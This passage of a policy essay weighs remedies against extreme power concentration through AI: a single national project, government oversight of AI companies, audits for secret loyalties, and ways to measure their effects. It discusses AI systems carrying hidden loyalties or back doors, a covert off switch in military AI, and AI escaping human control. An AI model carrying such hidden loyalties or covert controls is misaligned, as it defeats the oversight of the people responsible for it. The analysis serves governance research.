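The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would have no Western rivals able to expose a secret loyalty and no commercial reason to sell its most capable systems. It would also become more closely tied to the US government, because a president with limited attention could work much more closely with one project than with five. This would give the project's leaders access to state resources and the president more direct access to the most powerful AI.

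Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and forbidding the project by law to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project could ignore these rules once it was powerful enough, or persuade the government to drop them. A company with strong rivals can't so easily stop selling its best products, because it would lose its customers. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but Forethought is very uncertain.

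People who worry most about AI escaping human control might accept a greater risk of a coup in return for fewer AI projects, because each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a dangerous system. People who expect developers to work out how to control AI have less reason to accept that risk.

An international project is another possibility. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the advantages and disadvantages and describes a preferred version. If several governments had to approve important decisions, an American president could not use the project alone. But unless some companies remained outside the project, it would have no independent competitors able to expose its secrets.

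Merger control would probably not prevent centralisation. Antitrust authorities can block mergers that companies initiate, but Congress could create a national project by law.

### Remedies that move power between companies and governments

Hadshar worries that some remedies would only be "shifting probability mass around". Government oversight of AI companies is one example. Inspectors who can enter a company and stop a dangerous model make a coup by its executives harder. But officials who control the inspectors can threaten the company or learn how to use its AI for themselves.

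Audits for secret loyalties could have a similar effect. Hadshar imagines a well-intentioned company that hides a loyalty in its military AI so it can deactivate the system if the government tries to seize power. An audit would remove that check along with more dangerous loyalties. The Defense Department's case against Anthropic shows that governments worry about such hidden control. The case relied at first on a claim, which turned out to be false, that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models.

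This isn't a strong reason to give up audits. A hidden off switch protects the public only while trustworthy people control it, and a dishonest executive could use it to disable the army during his own coup. A published rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would provide some of the same protection, and outsiders could check it. Audits also help against AI systems that have acquired dangerous goals by accident, so they would be useful even if no company ever planned a coup.

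A remedy can do what its supporters promise and still leave the total risk unchanged. The table uses invented numbers for the chance of extreme concentration by each route. In this example, at most one route can succeed, so the chances can be added. An oversight law halves the risk from company insiders but increases the risk from state leaders. A better version of the law limits how officials can use their new powers and lets courts review their decisions.

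| Route | No new law | Oversight law | Oversight law with limits on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by state leaders | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Coup by company insiders | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Economic dominance | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Epistemic interference | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The simple oversight law would look very successful in a study that looked only at companies. The law's effect on the total risk depends on how large each risk was to begin with. If company insiders posed a risk of 8 per cent and state leaders 1 per cent, halving the first would cut the total by four percentage points, and the risk from state leaders would have to grow fivefold to cancel the gain. Where courts are weak and the companies are small, state leaders may pose the greater risk, and the law could raise the total. Even if the two risks were equally likely, one could do more harm, because the resulting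 regime could be crueller or harder to reverse.

Qureshi asked Hadshar whom she would trust more if she had to choose. Hadshar saw no reliable answer. Some people would prefer Google to the US government as dictator of the world because they think Google would be more competent, while others would choose the government because it represents people and faces stronger checks. She compared the problem to writing the US Constitution, where each new check needed another to balance it, until the system seemed balanced enough.

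### How researchers could measure the effect

No study has directly measured whether an ordinary remedy changes the risk of extreme concentration. That outcome has never happened, so researchers can't observe it, but they could measure some of the steps that would lead to it.

Researchers could plant secret loyalties in test models and ask independent teams to find them. If four teams together found many more than one team did, that would support the argument for several rival developers. If they all used the same methods and missed the same loyalties, the 76 per cent in the earlier example would be far too optimistic. The experiment would not show whether real companies would choose to examine a rival's models or get enough access to do so.

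States adopt whistleblower laws at different times, which creates a natural experiment. Researchers could compare how many serious warnings employees raise before and after a law takes effect, and whether anyone acts on them. More warnings could mean that employees feel safer or that companies are behaving worse, so researchers would also have to investigate what the warnings were about.

Simulated crises could test the effects of wider access to strong AI. Former officials, judges and officers could play through an attempted seizure of power, with strong AI available to the legislature and courts in some sessions and only to the president in others. Players may be braver than they would be if they risked prison, but the exercise could still show whether legislators notice the danger earlier when they have their own AI.

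Experts could also estimate the probability of each route to concentrated power separately, with and without a given remedy. Their estimates would still be opinions, but would show whether those who favour oversight of companies also expect it to strengthen governments.

Procurement records may be the easiest place to start because the contracts already exist. Researchers could compare agencies that depend on one AI supplier with agencies that can choose among several, and see which suppliers keep their limits on surveillance or weapons when an agency objects. If suppliers with many competitors dropped these limits more often, that would be evidence that competition makes suppliers a weaker check on the state. However, the government keeps many of the most important contracts secret.
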